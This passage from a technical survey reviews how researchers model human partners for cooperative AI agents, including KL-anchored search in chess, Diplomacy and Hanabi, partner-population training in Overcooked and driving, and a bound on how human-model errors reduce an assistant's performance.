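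Search also improved the predicted distribution over moves. At the best settings, cross-entropy fell from 1.440 to 1.418 in chess and from 1.388 to 1.359 in Go. The researchers had to compute the probabilities from the formula that Grill and colleagues derived, because people sometimes play moves the search never tried, and giving such a move zero probability makes the cross-entropy infinite.

The gain from search was larger for stronger players and tended to grow when people had more time to think, which suggests that the search was supplying some of the planning that people do and clones leave out. The gain was 0.2 points for players rated about 1100, 0.5 for those rated about 1500 and 1.1 for those rated about 1900. For the 1900 group, it was 0.8 points in three-minute games and 2.2 in games that gave each player 15 minutes plus 15 seconds a move, although the last figure has a standard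 error of about half a point.

The win rates show that search made the clones much stronger, but no people played against these programs, so the rates don't show whether the clones with search were as strong as a player rated 1900.

Better networks have since improved the prediction of human chess moves more than search did. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) compared several programs on the same set of online games. Its own network, Maia-3, predicted 57.1% of moves without search, compared with 51.6% for the original Maia networks. Allie, an earlier program that searches longer in positions where it predicts a person would think longer, scored 55.9% with search and 55.7% without. A good enough imitation policy apparently learns some of what search would add.

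Search still makes the very best players' moves much easier to predict. In *Matilda*, Carlson (2026) used the chess engine Stockfish to evaluate the 16 most likely moves according to Maia-3, then trained a small network to adjust their probabilities. This replaces the fixed λ with a correction learned from human games. For players rated 2500 to 2800, cross-entropy improved by less than 1%. For players rated above 3000 in fast games, the share of moves predicted rose from 60.1% to 66.1%. That group had only 105 players, but 91% of them became easier to predict. Carlson also trained versions on the same data without the engine's evaluations, and attributes the gain to the evaluations.

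### Diplomacy, where everyone moves at once

Ordinary tree search assumes that players take turns and can see the whole position. In Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and they all give orders to their armies and fleets at the same time. A player can rarely win without help from others. In the no-press version, players can't talk, so they can signal their intentions only through their moves.

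For this game Jacob and colleagues developed piKL-Hedge, which chooses its orders for a turn as follows:

1. A clone trained on human games proposes up to 30 likely sets of orders for each player.
2. Each player's policy is set to a mixture of the clone's preferences and the average reward that each set of orders has earned so far, with λ controlling the balance.
3. The program samples orders for everyone, and a network trained on human games estimates how well each player would do.
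4. It updates the averages and repeats steps 2 and 3 several hundred times.
5. The program then plays according to its average policy over all the rounds.

The policies in step 2 approach the exponential formula over the rounds, so each player responds to the others while staying close to how people play.

The researchers tested each version by putting one copy in a game with six copies of the clone. A player as good as the clone would average one seventh of the points, or 14.3%.

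| Version | Average score against six clones |
|---|---|
| piKL-Hedge, λ = 0.1 | 21.1% |
| piKL-Hedge, λ = 0.01 | 44.2% |
| piKL-Hedge, λ = 0.001 | 52.7% |
| piKL-Hedge, λ = 0.00001 | 46.9% |
| Same search with no anchor | 46.5% |

At a λ of 0.1, the program predicted human orders about as well as the clone and scored about 50% more than a clone would. Anchored search therefore made the program stronger in Diplomacy without hurting prediction, but it did not improve prediction as it had in chess and Go. At a λ of 0.001, the program predicted human orders less well than the clone but better than the search with no anchor.

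The KL-anchored search also scored higher than the search with no anchor. A Diplomacy player does better by correctly predicting what the others will do, and the search with no anchor predicts moves that people, and policies trained to imitate them, do not make. In a purely competitive game, a penalty on departing from human play should only make winning harder.

### Playing better than the assumed partner

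With a single λ, piKL assumes that every player, including the agent, departs from the anchor to the same degree. This assumption is reasonable for modelling a group of people but poorly suited to designing an agent that helps them, because the agent should expect people to act like humans and respond as well as it can.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, therefore drew each simulated player's λ at random in every round of the search, from 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 with equal probability. High values represent people who play much as the clone does, and low values represent people who plan more carefully. The agent then chose its own orders with λ at 0.0001, so it generally treated the others as more human-like than itself. On the first turn, it used higher values throughout so that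 its openings would look more like people's.

If the other players' λ is very large and the agent's is zero, the others are plain clones and the agent plays a best response to them. If everyone's λ is zero, the method searches for an equilibrium without using human data. The setting used for Diplomacy lies between these extremes and models people as having human habits, without assuming they make every blunder that a clone makes.

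Bakhtin and colleagues also used this search during self-play training to teach the agent which positions are good when the players are strong but human-like. Keeping the anchor throughout training mattered. Another agent, which started from networks trained on human games but then trained without an anchor, got progressively worse at predicting human moves.

They then ran a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one program. The people knew that a program was playing but not which player it was. Four programs played 50 games each:

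| Program | Average score | Rank among the 43 participants with at least five games |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High (trained with λ of 0.01 or 0.1) | 27% ± 4% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low (trained with λ of 0.0001 or 0.1) | 26% ± 4% | 3 |
| Best response to a clone | 23% ± 4% | 6 |
| Self-play without human data | 13% ± 3% | 32 |

The ranks are based on ratings that adjust for opponents' strength and starting country. The top-ranked person averaged 25% over 13 games. Two people had higher averages than the Diplodocus programs, but one had played two games and the other only one.

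The self-play program scored slightly less than an equal share, so learning from human data clearly helped. The tournament is much weaker evidence on whether the anchored agents were better than the best response to a clone, because the scores are only 3 or 4 points apart and each has a standard error of 4. The gap was much larger in games among a mixed group of Diplomacy programs, where the two Diplodocus agents averaged 29% and 28% and the best response to a clone averaged 18%, all with standard errors of about 1 point. Three expert players reviewed anonymised tournament games, and each picked a Diplodocus agent as the strongest player and a Diplodocus agent as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

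The tournament had one organisational problem. A contractor ended some of the first 80 or so games earlier than the rules allowed.

### Hanabi with human partners

Hanabi is a better test of assistance than Diplomacy because its players share one score, whereas only one player can win a game of Diplomacy. In the two-player version, each player sees the other's cards but not their own, and they use a limited supply of hints to work out which cards to play. The highest score is 25, and a pair that makes three wrong plays gets zero.

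Jacob and colleagues had already tried anchored search in Hanabi. Their clone predicted 63.6% of people's moves, while search with no anchor predicted 25.3%. With λ set to 10, anchored search predicted moves about as well as the clone and raised a pair's average score from 8.8 to 15.2. Much of the gain came from avoiding games in which the pair lost all its points.

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, turned this into a way to train a partner for people. Starting from a clone of about 240,000 online games, they used an anchor three times:

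1. To build a better human model, they generated 250,000 games between simulated players who used anchored search, with λ varying around 1, 2, 5 and 10. A new network learned to imitate these players, with λ as an input, so it can act as a stronger or weaker person on request.
2. They trained an agent by reinforcement learning to play well with this human model. The agent chose the action with the highest Q(a) + λ log τ(a), where τ was the original clone and λ was 0.1. A move that people make 1% of the time therefore had to be worth about 0.4 points more than a move they make half the time.
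3. During real games, the agent ran another search, this time anchored to its own trained policy. The aim was to catch serious mistakes in situations it had never met in training.

The anchor in the second step is meant to stop reinforcement learning from exploiting errors in the human model. The comparison agent, a best response trained with the original clone and no anchor, averaged 23.2 points with the clone, while two copies of the clone averaged only 19.7. Hu and colleagues suspected that the agent was exploiting the clone's flaws.

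In the first study, 56 testers of varied skill each played with the anchored agent, the comparison agent and a human expert, in random order. Each expert had played Hanabi for more than 500 hours. The testers hadn't met the experts before and couldn't talk to them.

| Testers | With a human expert | With the unanchored best response | With the anchored agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 56 | 14.5 ± 1.5 | 16.7 ± 1.3 | 17.2 ± 1.3 |
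| 17 beginners | 9.1 ± 2.7 | 14.8 ± 2.4 | 14.5 ± 2.6 |
| 23 intermediate players | 14.6 ± 2.3 | 19.5 ± 1.6 | 18.5 ± 1.8 |
| 14 experts | 23.1 ± 0.6 | 16.9 ± 2.4 | 19.3 ± 2.1 |

The remaining two testers were newcomers. Both agents scored higher on average than the human experts, except when the tester was also an expert. Experts share well-known conventions, and most play on websites other than the one that supplied the training data. The two agents' scores were too close to tell apart, so this study gives no clear evidence that anchoring helped.

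Hu and colleagues suspected that anchoring would help more with strong players and ran a second study, in which experts alternated between the two agents for up to 20 games. The experts averaged 22.2 points with the anchored agent and 21.2 with the other (p = .097), and got perfect scores in 32% and 23% of games, respectively (p = .058). Neither difference reached the usual threshold for significance, and the experts knew which agent they were playing with.

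Even if the advantage is real, it is unclear which of the three steps produced it, because the researchers could not run enough games to test each step separately. The method has still been influential, and a 2025 Hanabi challenge uses human proxies built with a similar penalty.

### How much human data an anchor needs

The Hanabi agent needed about 240,000 human games and, for its first step alone, 500 graphics processors running for 42 hours. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) tested how little human data is enough for simulated driving. They trained cars by self-play to reach a destination without crashing or leaving the road, and added a KL penalty for departing from a policy trained to imitate human drivers. The penalty anchors learning instead of search. Each training run covered 20 billion steps, or about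 63 years of driving.

They then placed each trained car in traffic where everyone else followed a recorded path:

| Human driving behind the anchor | Collisions the car caused | All collisions | Drove off the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% |

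Anchoring the car's policy to thirty minutes of recorded human driving cut the collisions it caused by about two thirds. An imitation model trained on 52 days of driving caused collisions in 1.6% of scenes. Reinforcement learning can teach the car most of what it needs to know, so the recordings only have to show which of many workable driving styles people use. But an anchor trained on ten minutes of recordings was poor, and total collisions went up. All the anchored cars also left the road more often than the car with no anchor.

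The recorded drivers could not react, so a car might score well here and still confuse a real driver trying to predict it. That makes this a weaker test of coordination than the Hanabi games, which involved live partners.

Anchored search can also supply training examples for another model. In *DipLLM*, Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025) used piKL-Hedge to evaluate Diplomacy orders and trained a language model to reproduce the policies it found. In no-press games, the resulting program beat Cicero, an earlier Diplomacy agent that also relied on anchored search. Xu and colleagues report that it used 1.5% as much training data as Cicero, although they had to estimate Cicero's amount from the number of processors it used. These games were between programs, so they don't show how well the language model would work with people.

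### What anchoring cannot repair

Anchored search multiplies the clone's probabilities, so an action with a probability of zero stays at zero however good it is. Very unlikely actions have nearly the same problem. In Hanabi with λ at 10, an advantage of 25 points, the score of a perfect game, multiplies an action's odds by only about 12. If a move is 500 times less likely than another under the clone, it will still be about 40 times less likely after the search, even with that advantage. Programs that search only the clone's most likely actions, as in Diplomacy, exclude all others.

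When an assistant acts unlike any recorded partner, the imitation policy may give an action low probability because of missing data instead of a human preference. Search can correct the policy if the mistake loses enough reward. When the loss is small, as with a wrong step in Overcooked, search will mostly keep the policy's prediction.

Anchored search also preserves the clone's blending of different people. Suppose a clone without memory picks a random direction around the Coordination Ring on every trip. If both directions are equally good, it will still do so after anchored search, because the exponential factors for the two directions are equal. Changing λ won't fix this, but giving the clone a memory might.

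Search can also make a good clone worse if the reward is wrong. Suppose the commuter who walks to work by route A every day likes a bakery on the way. A clone gives A a probability of 0.90 and the other two routes 0.05 each. The designer's reward counts only speed, and values A at 1 and the others at 2 and 1.5. The anchored model lowers the probability of A to 0.80 when λ is 1, and to 0.23 when λ is 0.25. It predicts the commuter less accurately as search raises its score on the designer's reward. Experiments in chess, Go and Hanabi could not reveal this problem because those games have fixed scoring rules. In a full assistance game, the designer would need a sound reward for every goal the person might have.

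Finally, the designer has to choose λ. Its value depends on the scale of the rewards, which is partly why 10 worked in Hanabi and 0.1 in Diplomacy. It also depends on whom the model represents. In chess, a c_puct of 5 gave the best predictions for players rated about 1100 and 1500, and 2 was best for those rated about 1900. Laidlaw and colleagues likewise had to tune c_puct for the anchored human models in their Minecraft task. Designers usually try several values and keep the one that best predicts held-out human play, which requires more recordings. Choosing λ by score instead tends to produce a simulated person who plays better than real people do.

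## Training with a population of simulated partners

Anchored search still produces a single human model, or a few versions of one at different strengths. An alternative is to train the assistant with many different simulated partners, none of which has to model a person accurately. Researchers hope that the partners together cover what people might do, so that a new person will play enough like some of them for the assistant to work well with that person. They call the problem of working with an unfamiliar partner, without any practice together, zero-shot coordination.

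Write π_1, …, π_K for the partners. In each training game the agent plays with one of them, chosen at random, and it learns the policy π_R that maximises its average return:

(1/K) Σ_k J(π_k, π_R)

The partners don't change while the agent trains, so this is again a single-agent problem, with the partner's identity k hidden instead of the goal. An agent with a memory can infer k from the partner's actions:

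b_new(k) ∝ b(k) · π_k(a^H | s)

Suppose half the partners always go clockwise round the Coordination Ring and half always go anticlockwise. An agent that ignores its partner's direction will keep blocking half of them, so training rewards it for watching its partner's first trip and then going the same way.

### Fictitious Co-Play

Strouse and colleagues designed Fictitious Co-Play around two ways in which people differ. They have different habits where several would work equally well, such as which side to pass someone on, and they have different levels of skill. The method works as follows:

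1. Train 32 agents by self-play, each from different random starting weights. They never meet, so they can settle on different habits.
2. Keep three saved copies, or checkpoints, of each agent: one from before any training, one from the point where it earned about half its final reward, and the finished agent.
3. Freeze all 96 copies and train a new agent with a randomly chosen copy in each game.

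Because the partners are frozen, the new agent has to adapt to them. The saved copies require no extra training, because every training run produces them anyway. But the method replaces human data with a lot of computation. It needs 33 runs of a billion steps each, or about 210 years of nonstop play at the speed people played.

Strouse and colleagues then tested which kinds of variety mattered. In one version, they kept only the fully trained partners. In others, they also varied the size of the partners' networks and whether they had a memory. The table shows the average number of soups each version delivered with its test partner in a 540-step game.

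| Test partner | Full method | Finished partners only | Full method, varied networks | Finished partners only, varied networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human proxy | 10.6 | 4.7 | 9.9 | 7.0 |
| Varied self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 | 11.1 | 8.6 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 8.4 | 3.2 |

Deliveries with the human proxy fell by more than half when the earlier checkpoints were left out of training. Thirty-two experts with different habits were evidently not enough, because none of them was slow or incompetent. Varying the networks recovered some of the loss but didn't improve results when the checkpoints were included.

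A third of the partners were untrained networks, which act almost at random. No person plays like that, but practising with them probably teaches the agent to do the whole job alone when it has to. The experiment removed the untrained and half-trained partners together, so it doesn't show which of them helped more.

The benefit of adding partners levelled off. The final agent and the proxy delivered 8.4 soups when the population had 4 self-play agents instead of 32, and 10.8 when it had 128. Strouse and colleagues warn that a more complex game might need an unrealistically large population.

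### Fictitious Co-Play with people

In the study with 114 people, each person played four games in every kitchen, with a different agent each time, and earned 10 cents for every dish served. After every second game, they rated their preference between their last two partners. The agents all used the same learning algorithm and type of network and differed only in their training partners.

People delivered more soups with the Fictitious Co-Play agent than with the self-play agent, the agent trained with a clone, or an agent from a population of 32 that had learned together (p < .001 for each). As in 2019, the clone-trained agent outscored the self-play agent. Its score did not differ significantly from that of the agent from the population of 32, but people preferred the clone-trained agent.

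People also preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agent to each of the others, though its advantage over the clone-trained agent was barely significant (p = .047). In the Asymmetric Advantages and Forced Coordination layouts, they sometimes preferred a different agent. The evidence that the Fictitious Co-Play agent scored higher is much stronger than the evidence that people liked it more.

The Fictitious Co-Play agent's behaviour suggests why it scored well. People in the study rarely moved, and an agent trained by self-play would never have trained with a partner like that, whereas the Fictitious Co-Play agent had. It spent more of its time moving than the other agents did in every kitchen except Forced Coordination, which suggests that it got stuck behind people less often. In kitchens with two pots, it used both about equally, as people did, while the other agents strongly favoured one.

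This result qualifies the conclusion that Carroll and colleagues drew in 2019, when their only population consisted of three agents. The 2021 study shows that an agent that never practised with a model of a person can work better with people than a clone-trained agent does. Training a good partner in these kitchens therefore does not require human data.

The comparison doesn't rule out a benefit from human-like partners, because the agents' training partners differed in both realism and variety. The clone-trained agent had one partner, while the Fictitious Co-Play agent had 96. The clone also had little data to learn from. Strouse and colleagues recorded only five games of 1,200 steps in each kitchen and used half of that data for the proxy. Their own method also made some use of human recordings, since they chose the population size by the agent's score with the proxy.

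### Partners with private preferences

Even the half-trained partners in Fictitious Co-Play were learning to score as many points as possible. In *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023) objected that people often have other goals. They built a kitchen called Distant Tomato, where three onions or three tomatoes make a soup but the tomatoes take longer to fetch. All the self-play agents learned to cook only onion soup. When a person collected tomatoes, an agent trained with these partners still put onions in the same pot, which made the soup worthless.

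Their method, hidden-utility self-play, gives each partner a private reward:

R_w = w_1 φ_1 + w_2 φ_2 + … + w_m φ_m

Each φ records whether an event happened, such as picking up a tomato or delivering a soup, and its weight w sets how much this partner likes or dislikes the event. To build the population, Yu and colleagues chose many sets of weights at random. For each set they trained a pair of agents, one to maximise the private reward and the other to maximise the ordinary score. They kept the agents with private rewards, then discarded any that caused much the same events as another.

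These agents made up half of a population of 36. The other half came from maximum-entropy population training, an extension of Fictitious Co-Play that gives partners a bonus for varied behaviour across the group. The final agent trained with the whole population.

Yu and colleagues prove that for any policy that depends only on the current state, some private reward makes that policy part of an equilibrium, where neither player gains by changing alone. A private reward of zero everywhere satisfies this trivially, because it makes every policy equally good for that player. The theorem therefore doesn't show that random weights on a short list of events will produce the habits people have. The designer must also know the game well enough to choose the events.

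The final agent still maximises the ordinary score. It cooks tomato soup with a tomato lover because that is how to score points with such a partner. If the person's favourite dish earned no points, the agent would have no reason to help make it. In a full assistance game, the preference would be part of θ and count towards the players' shared reward.

The difference was largest with a scripted partner that only put tomatoes into pots. In Distant Tomato, the hidden-utility agent scored 278 with this partner, while agents trained with three other kinds of population scored between 16 and 23. The advantage mostly disappeared with clones of the 2019 players in the older, onion-only kitchens. In Counter Circuit, the hidden-utility agent scored about 107 and the agent trained with a maximum-entropy population scored about 110. Yu and colleagues attributed this to the clones, which reproduced only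 a narrow range of the players' behavior.

Sixty volunteers aged 18 to 30 took part in the human study. They were divided among five kitchens, so only about 12 played in each. The volunteers first played freely to explore how the agents behaved, and ranked the agents by how much they helped. They then tried to score as high as possible.

The volunteers clearly preferred the hidden-utility agent in free play. When they played for points, the agents did about equally well in Asymmetric Advantages and Coordination Ring, but the hidden-utility agent did significantly better in Counter Circuit. In Many Orders, a new kitchen with three pots, people scored 383 with the hidden-utility agent and between 317 and 324 with the others. It took an average of 5.6 soups from the middle pot, which the other agents mostly neglected. In Distant Tomato, only the hidden-utility agent ever correctly added tomatoes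 to a pot that already held some.

People who were asked to explore probably played more unusually than they would in ordinary use, which would favour an agent trained with unusual partners. The study had no agent trained with partners cloned from human recordings, so it can't show whether private preferences are a better source of partners than those recordings.

### A generative model of partners

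A fixed population contains only the partners that someone trained. Liang and colleagues developed GAMMA (Generative Agent Modeling for Multi-agent Adaptation), which learns from recorded games and can then produce new partners, including ones that fall between the recorded players in style. GAMMA is a variational autoencoder, which consists of two networks. The encoder reads a recorded game and summarises the player's style as a list of 16 numbers, z. The decoder takes z and the game so far and predicts the player's next action. Training maximises

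E[ Σ_t log p(a_t | z, h_t) ] − β KL( q(z | game) ‖ N(0, I) )

where h_t is the player's own history before action a_t, and q is the encoder's distribution over z. The first term rewards accurate prediction, as in behavior cloning. The second keeps the values of z close to N(0, I), a standard bell curve in each of the 16 dimensions, so that a value drawn at random from that curve will usually make sense to the decoder. To create a partner, the trainer draws a new z, holds it fixed for one game and lets the decoder choose the actions.

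The recorded players can be people or programs. For programs, Liang and colleagues generated 100,000 games between members of a simulated population. They had far fewer human games, so they also devised a way to steer a model trained on simulated games with a few human recordings. They ran the human games through the encoder, averaged the resulting values to get z̄, and drew partners from N(z̄, I) instead of N(0, I). They also adjusted the decoder to fit the human recordings.

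Steering moves the centre of the population without narrowing its spread, so the population still includes partners that no recorded person resembles. Because the new centre is an average, it may not resemble any recorded person either. If half the recorded people had values near −2 on some dimension and half near 2, the new centre would be near zero.

The human study had 80 online participants and used two kitchens, Counter Circuit and a harder version called Multi-strategy Counter, in which cooks can make onion or tomato soup and a wrong ingredient can ruin the dish. Nine agents took part in 60-second games. Three had trained with ordinary simulated populations, including one built by CoMeDi, a method for finding partners that play well with copies of themselves but badly with one another.

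| Source of training partners | Counter Circuit | Multi-strategy Counter |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious Co-Play population | 26 | 34 |
| Generative model of that population | 58 | 65 |
| CoMeDi population | 57 | 27 |
| Generative model of that population | 72 | 35 |
| Maximum-entropy population | 76 | 64 |
| Generative model of that population | 81 | 88 |
| Clone of human players | 54 | 85 |
| Generative model of human players | 60 | 78 |
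| Generative model of the maximum-entropy population, steered towards human players | 91 | 93 |

The scores have standard errors of 1 to 3 points. Replacing a simulated population with a generative model of it raised the score every time, although the gain for the maximum-entropy population in Counter Circuit was not significant (p = .64). With human recordings alone, the generative model scored higher than the clone in Counter Circuit and lower in the other kitchen, though the latter difference was not significant (p = .07).

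A generative model can't produce a strategy that is missing from its training data. In Multi-strategy Counter, an onion cook and a tomato cook can spoil each other's soup and leave the game stuck. CoMeDi avoids pairs of partners that do this, so its population contained no tomato cooks, and the generative model trained on that population produced none either. The agent trained with the population and the agent trained with the model both did poorly with people.

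The agent trained with the steered partners scored highest in both kitchens. Liang and colleagues report that it beat the best competing methods by 60% and 43%, but the scores in their table show leads of 20% and 9%. In Multi-strategy Counter, its lead over the clone-trained agent was not significant (p = .43). Some of the other p-values are implausibly small for a study of 80 people (the lowest is about 10^−113), possibly because the analysis treated repeated measurements from the same person as independent.

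### Identifying the partner during play

An agent trained with GAMMA has to learn on its own to distinguish between kinds of partner. Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) made this a separate step in TALENTS, a method presented in *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration*. They trained a similar autoencoder on games between simulated agents and sorted the values of z into clusters, each representing a broad strategy. During training, the assistant received its partner's cluster as an input, and this input raised or lowered its preference for each action.

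With a person, the assistant has to infer the cluster. It keeps a weight w_c for each of the K clusters and updates all of them after every action a that the person takes:

u_c ∝ w_c · p_c(a)^η

w_c(new) = (1 − α) u_c + α/K

Here p_c(a) is the probability that the decoder gives to action a for a partner from cluster c. When η is 1, the first line is Bayes' rule. The second line, from the fixed share algorithm, returns a little weight to every cluster so that no cluster's weight falls to zero. The assistant then plays as if the person belonged to the cluster with the most weight.

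Suppose one cluster goes clockwise on 90% of trips and another goes anticlockwise on 90%. A person makes ten clockwise trips and then changes direction for good. With Bayes' rule alone, the assistant would need eleven anticlockwise trips before it gave the anticlockwise cluster more weight. If η is 1 and α is 0.05, the weight of that cluster never falls below 0.025, and two trips are enough. When Li and colleagues switched simulated partners halfway through a game, a version without the second line failed to adjust and scored less in the second half.

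The human study used a modified Overcooked with timed orders, two recipes and three cooking stations. Each of the 119 participants played three four-minute rounds in one of three kitchens, with a different agent as their partner each time: TALENTS, GAMMA, and an ordinary best response to a simulated population. TALENTS scored significantly higher than both others. People also rated it above the ordinary best response for fluency and trust. The degrees of freedom in the reported tests suggest that the analysis covered about 86 people's scores and 64 people's ratings after inactive players and careless answers were removed.

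None of these agents had trained on human recordings, so the study compared TALENTS only with GAMMA in its unsteered form. The longer version, *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), notes that the agents had to act more slowly than in training. The game ran at ten steps a second, but people managed only three or four actions a second.

TALENTS performed poorly in Forced Coordination, where neither cook can deliver a soup alone. It averaged 28 points with simulated partners, compared with 41 for GAMMA and 70 for the ordinary best response. According to the longer paper, the cause was partners who hardly contributed. The training procedure was designed to choose difficult partners more often, so the agent spent much of its practice with partners who gave it almost no chance to score.

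### Blocked states and varied kitchens

Two methods from 2026 create variety by changing the situation that the partners face. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, from May, each partner loses points for coming close to a chosen state of the game. If s* is the blocked state, the partner's reward becomes

R(s, a, s′) − α / ( ‖s′ − s*‖ + ε )

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero and α sets the size of the penalty. A partner that has to avoid one corner of the kitchen must still deliver soup, so it finds another route. A single network takes the blocked state as an input and can play all of these partners. The assistant learns alongside it, training half the time with this network and half with a copy of itself, and it receives the ordinary reward.

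Blocking the wrong state produces a useless partner, such as a cook who can never pick up an ingredient. The method therefore estimates how much each block reduces the reward and gradually stops choosing blocks that reduce it a lot. In Counter Circuit, trained agents from separate training runs averaged 168 points when paired with one another. Choosing blocked states evenly reduced this to 119, and removing the partners with blocked states reduced it to 38.

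In the human study, 40 participants each played 35 one-minute games, one with each of seven agents in each of the five standard kitchens, without knowing which agent was which. The agent trained with blocked states had the highest average score in every kitchen, both with people and with human proxies. It also had the fewest collisions per delivery and the best ratings for teamwork. However, the researchers tuned its penalty and the number of blocked states separately for each kitchen, while the other methods mostly used the same settings in every kitchen, so some of the agent's lead may come from tuning.

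In November, Zhang and colleagues trained an agent while varying both the partners and the kitchens. For partners, they used early, middle and late checkpoints of six self-play agents. Jha and colleagues had already tried varying both, but their standard networks performed poorly. Zhang and colleagues' agent also learned to predict the next state of the game, which seems to have helped because it requires anticipating what the partner will do. Without this task, the agent worked noticeably less well with separately trained agents.

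The agent learned to distinguish partners by skill. A simple classifier trained on the agent's internal activity could predict better than chance whether the partner was an early, middle or late checkpoint, and it became more accurate as the game went on. The agent also acted on this information. In one Coordination Ring situation, it held an onion while the nearer pot contained one onion and the further pot contained two. With a skilled partner, it usually used the nearer pot, apparently relying on the partner to add the last onion. With a poor partner, it tended to use the further pot, so that at least one soup would start cooking.

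On average, the 73 people in their study scored significantly higher with the new agent than with any of the five others, which included Fictitious Co-Play, CoMeDi and a maximum-entropy population. They also rated it more adaptable and less frustrating. Most of the other agents had trained in the kitchen used for the test, but the new agent had not. It also had the highest average score with human proxies across the five standard kitchens.

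### What human data adds

Experiments with people have given conflicting results on whether it is better to train with a cloned partner or a simulated population. Fictitious Co-Play clearly outscored the clone-trained agent in the 2021 study. But in the study by Liang and colleagues, Fictitious Co-Play scored less than half as much as the clone-trained agent in both kitchens.

Their version of Fictitious Co-Play used 8 self-play agents instead of 32 and trained the final agent for 100 million steps instead of a billion. The smaller population probably doesn't explain the reversal, because when Strouse and colleagues used 8 self-play agents, deliveries with the proxy fell modestly, from 10.6 to 9.1. The shorter training may matter more, but nobody has tested this directly.

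In the same study by Liang and colleagues, the results with a better population depended on the kitchen. The agent trained with a maximum-entropy population beat the clone-trained agent 76 to 54 in Counter Circuit but lost to it 64 to 85 in Multi-strategy Counter. Multi-strategy Counter offers a choice of recipes, and simulated players can easily miss one that people like. Human recordings may be most useful in tasks like this, where people do things that an agent playing for points would have no incentive to try.

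The later studies can't show whether agents trained without human data outperform clone-trained agents, because the human tests of hidden-utility self-play, TALENTS, state blocking and varied kitchens all lacked a clone-trained agent. They do show that agents trained without human data have improved, at least compared with one another.

Comparing the steered and unsteered versions of GAMMA is the best way to judge what human recordings add, since both start from the same maximum-entropy population. With human partners, steering raised the score from 81 to 91 in Counter Circuit and from 88 to 93 in Multi-strategy Counter. Going by the standard errors, the first gain is fairly clear, but the second could be chance. A few dozen recordings therefore seem to help even when a good simulated population is available, though the benefit is smaller than the score differences between simulated populations.

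Steering can help because the agent maximises its average score across its partners, so the mix of partners affects every decision it makes before it has worked out what kind of partner it has. Suppose it can leave an onion on the counter at the start of a game, which gains 20 points if the partner uses the onion and loses 5 if not. If one partner in ten would use it, the average effect is 0.1 × 20 − 0.9 × 5 = −2.5 points, so the agent learns not to leave it. If a third would use it, the average is about +3.3, so the agent learns to leave it. Adding simulated partners that don't resemble any real person can therefore make the agent worse with real people, even if the population also includes some realistic partners.

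Training with a more varied population of partners doesn't always produce a better agent. Zhang and colleagues measured how differently the members of each population acted in the same situations. On a scale where zero means identical behaviour, CoMeDi's population scored 0.43, the maximum-entropy population 0.34, Fictitious Co-Play 0.31 and their own 0.30. People did best with the agent trained with the least varied population, although training in many kitchens also helped that agent. Such a measure would also count two cooks as varied if they took different routes but only ever carried onions, even though they were trying to do the same thing.

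Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *PopGen*, try to get realistic variety without recordings. A language model writes descriptions of ways to play, such as specialising in carrying onions to the pot, selects the best ones, and turns each into a short program that acts as a training partner. The researchers tested the agent trained with these programs only with scripted partners, not people. In Overcooked, it averaged 31 with whichever scripted partner suited it least, compared with 11 for CoMeDi and zero for Fictitious Co-Play. But its scores varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 45.

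Human recordings also have gaps. For Counter Circuit, Liang and colleagues steered their simulated partners with the 2019 recordings, from which Carroll and colleagues had removed the lowest-scoring games. This shifted the partners towards reasonably competent players, but about half of the people in the 2024 study described themselves as Overcooked novices.

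## How errors in the human model become errors in the help

However researchers build a human model, it will behave differently from the people who later use the assistant. Some of these differences ruin the help and others have no effect on it.

### A bound on the damage

Total variation measures how far apart two probability distributions are. For distributions p and q over the same actions it is

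TV(p, q) = ½ Σ_a | p(a) − q(a) |

If a person turns left with probability 0.70 and right with probability 0.30, and the model's probabilities are 0.69 and 0.31, the total variation distance between them is 0.01. Suppose that this distance between the person's policy π_H and the model π_M is at most ε for every situation and goal, that each step's reward lies between 0 and R, and that rewards are not discounted.

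Now imagine two copies of a game with the same assistant, the same start and the same goal. The person plays in one copy and the model in the other. While the copies are identical, the random draws can be matched up so that the person and the model choose the same action with probability at least 1 − ε. Each step therefore adds at most ε to the chance that the copies have separated, so by step t this chance is at most tε, and it can never exceed 1. Once they have separated, their rewards on any step can differ by up to R. Adding this up over T steps gives

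| J(π_H, π_R) − J(π_M, π_R) | ≤ R Σ_{t=1}^{T} min(1, tε)

This holds for any fixed assistant π_R. Call the right-hand side B. A further argument limits what the person loses because the assistant trained with the model:

1. Take the assistant that would have been best with the person. With the model, it scores at most B less than it would with the person.
2. The best response to the model scores at least as much with the model as that assistant does.
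3. With the person, the best response to the model scores at most B less than it does with the model.

So training with the model costs at most 2B, provided that training really finds the best response.

With ε at 0.01 and R at 1, B is 0.55 for a 10-step task, where a pair can earn at most 10 points. For a 400-step task, the length of the simulated Overcooked games in the 2019 study, B is 350.5. The limit on the training loss, 2B, is then 701, which exceeds the 400 points a pair can earn. To guarantee a loss of at most 40 points, ε would have to be about 0.00025, or one action in 4,000. People differ from one another by far more than that, so no single model could be that close to all of them.

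The bound is loose for many tasks, but some tasks come close to it. Suppose the assistant and its partner earn one point for every step a tower stands. The model never knocks the tower over, but the person does so with probability 0.01 on each step. If nobody can rebuild the tower, they average 400 points with the model as the partner and about 97 with the person. If the assistant can rebuild it before the next step, the average loss is only about 4 points. ε is the same in both cases, so it can't be used on its own to tell whether the loss will be 4 points or 303.

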